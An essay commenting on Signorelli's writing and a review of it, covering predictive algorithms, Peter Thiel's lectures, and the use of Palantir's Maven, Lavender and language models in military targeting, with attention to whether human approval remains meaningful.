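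Fontana also mentions algorithms that make predictions about individuals, which she calls "oracular". In episode 100 of CRASH, Signorelli had worried about handing decisions to such software. A prediction can do harm even when nobody hands over a decision, because the person who hears it may act on it. This happens in *Macbeth*, one of the works Fontana says he draws on, when the witches tell Macbeth that he will be king and he murders the king to make it so. Today, a university's software might tell a student that she has a 30% chance of finishing a mathematics degree. If she then switches to another subject, the university counts the prediction as correct, but it will never know whether she would have finished. To measure the effect of its forecasts, it would have to withhold them from some students, chosen at random, and compare those students with the rest.

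Fontana's short, friendly review calls the book's survey of digital "realities" both disturbing and fascinating. She praises its flowing style, its many recent examples and the questions that hold the reader's attention. Her only criticism is that the exposition is "at times repeated", though she says the repetition makes the direction of Signorelli's thinking clear. She adds that many of the sources in his notes are available online for readers who want to go further.

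She opens with a line from the book in which Signorelli says that we can equip ourselves with the necessary "antibodies". This is sensible advice for someone looking at Lil Miquela or a startup's promotional video, but it helps much less with the financial side of his thesis. A reader who sees through the hype may still have a pension fund that owns Nvidia shares, and will lose money if he is right about the bubble. Here, his 2017 view that individual adaptation is not enough seems better.

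### Thiel, Palantir and AI in war

Signorelli spoke at the 2025 International Journalism Festival and has continued to release episodes of CRASH, including one on 17 December 2025 about Peter Thiel and the "false prophets" of AI. Thiel, an American investor, co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. That autumn he had given private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, who he said would win power by promising to protect people from catastrophes, including one caused by AI. Thiel named the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, as an example of such a figure.

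Thiel has a point that governments often keep powers they acquire in an emergency. But his argument applies equally to every proposal to limit a technology on safety grounds, whether the danger is imaginary or enormous, so it cannot help anyone tell the two apart.

Signorelli also writes about Palantir in "Che cosa fa l'intelligenza artificiale in guerra" ("What AI does in war"), his article in Guerre di Rete's *Geopolitica tecnologica* (2026), a summary of that April's work. He discusses Maven, a Palantir system that brings military data together on a map, and the military use of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. He is concerned about human control, and argues that when speed becomes the overriding aim, the person is almost in the machine's way. A system that officers bought to support their decisions risks making those decisions itself, while soldiers and officers merely certify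 their approval.

He thinks language models make this worse, and quotes a comparison with Maven, whose interface forces users to inspect and interpret the data on the map themselves. A generative model's answers are easier to obtain but harder to verify. An officer who looks at a vehicle on a satellite image can see that the image is blurred. If she instead reads a model's well-written sentence identifying the vehicle as a rocket launcher, she won't see the blur unless she checks the image.

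There is evidence for the first part of his argument. In an April 2024 report by the Israeli magazine +972, intelligence officers said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied this and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, every strike had human approval but involved little human judgment. But Lavender was a predictive system, not a language model, so the case suggests that haste can make human approval meaningless even without the fluent answers Signorelli fears.

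Commanders also choose to rush. Software that finds possible targets in a minute instead of an hour could leave an officer 59 more minutes to check each one. But if her superiors respond by asking for sixty times as many targets, she has less time for each. Requiring a human to approve each strike doesn't prevent this, because she can approve one in 20 seconds.

An army could test whether its officers are still deciding by borrowing a method from airport security. X-ray systems there sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary suitcase to check whether the screener notices. In an exercise, trainers could include targets they know are wrong. If the officers approve those as readily as the others, they are only certifying, as Signorelli says.
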